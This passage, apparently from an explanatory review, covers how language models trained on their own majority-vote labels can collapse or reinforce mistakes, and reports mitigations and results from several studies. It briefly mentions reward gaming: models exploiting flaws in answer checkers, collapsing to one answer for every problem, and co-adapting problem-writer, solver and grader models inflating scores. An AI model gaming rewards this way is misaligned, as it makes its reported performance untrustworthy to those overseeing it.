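Shafayat and colleagues selected easier problems without an answer key by keeping the one-third on which the model's samples agreed most. The model trained on this subset for three passes without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as when trained on all the problems with true answers. Those three passes took as many steps as one pass through the full set, so this run had gone well beyond the point at which the original run peaked.

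Taking more votes reduces only the error from random sampling. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The right answer wins the vote about 12% of the time with 33 samples, but only about 1% of the time with 129. Wang and colleagues prove that with more samples, the vote converges on the answer the model is most likely to give, and they point out that the votes can't be used to tell whether that answer is wrong.

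Wang and colleagues' method makes more cautious updates on problems where the samples disagree. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adapting the updates to the level of agreement raised final accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on the AMC and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH-500. The full method also changes the training objective and how it selects answers. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, its final accuracy with the smallest Qwen model was 45.3%, compared with 10.9% for standard majority-vote training. They report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons, but that count includes two in which every method collapsed.

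The method also stores answers on which all of a model's samples once agreed, and trains on them again if a later vote contradicts them. Without this step, label accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 gradually fell, and final accuracy was 56.3% instead of 58.4%. Because the stored answers can be wrong, the step can also preserve errors.

A stronger starting model can make the votes more useful. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved its test results, but not when the fine-tuning examples covered the same problems without the reasoning.

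Outside checks address the cause more directly. A program can run code against tests or check a proposed integral at sample points, and the result doesn't depend on what the model usually answers. He and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which rewards based on checking answers led to sustained improvement without the usual collapse. Such a check must not contain mistakes that the model can learn to exploit, as the decimal sums show.

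### What carries over from addition

Language models can reinforce their own mistakes. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

In the runs with majority votes, wrong rewards can also become more common during training, and the collapse is caused by the self-generated labels rather than the problems. Both findings resemble an error avalanche. However, the addition models receive no reward for agreeing with themselves, so addition has no direct counterpart to the reward failure in which a model gives the same answer to every problem.

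Training on wrong answers to some problems can even help a model solve others. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the rewards went mostly to wrong answers, and two other problems went from wrong to right. They had chosen favourable test cases, since the model had also corrected both problems when it trained on them directly. Still, the result shows that training on wrong answers to one problem doesn't always cause errors on others.

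In the remaining part of the addition mechanism, mistakes on easier problems carry over to harder ones. These studies don't show this happening in language models, so the comparison is still only an analogy. The closest language-model experiment among them had the opposite result. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled problems from an unlabelled pool over three rounds, adding harder ones as it improved, and label accuracy rose from round to round.

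Other systems generate the harder problems themselves. In R-Zero, as He and colleagues describe it, one model is rewarded for writing problems on which a second model's answers are about 50% consistent, and the second model learns from majority votes. This keeps the problems challenging, but it also selects those on which the vote is uncertain. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses a similar approach for questions about images. Its solver improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average benchmark accuracy was still rising in the fifth. Benchmark scores can rise while the labels on new problems get worse, so these gains don't rule out an avalanche that hasn't yet lowered the scores. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that the models that write, answer and grade the problems can adapt to one another while independent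 measures of performance stagnate or decline.
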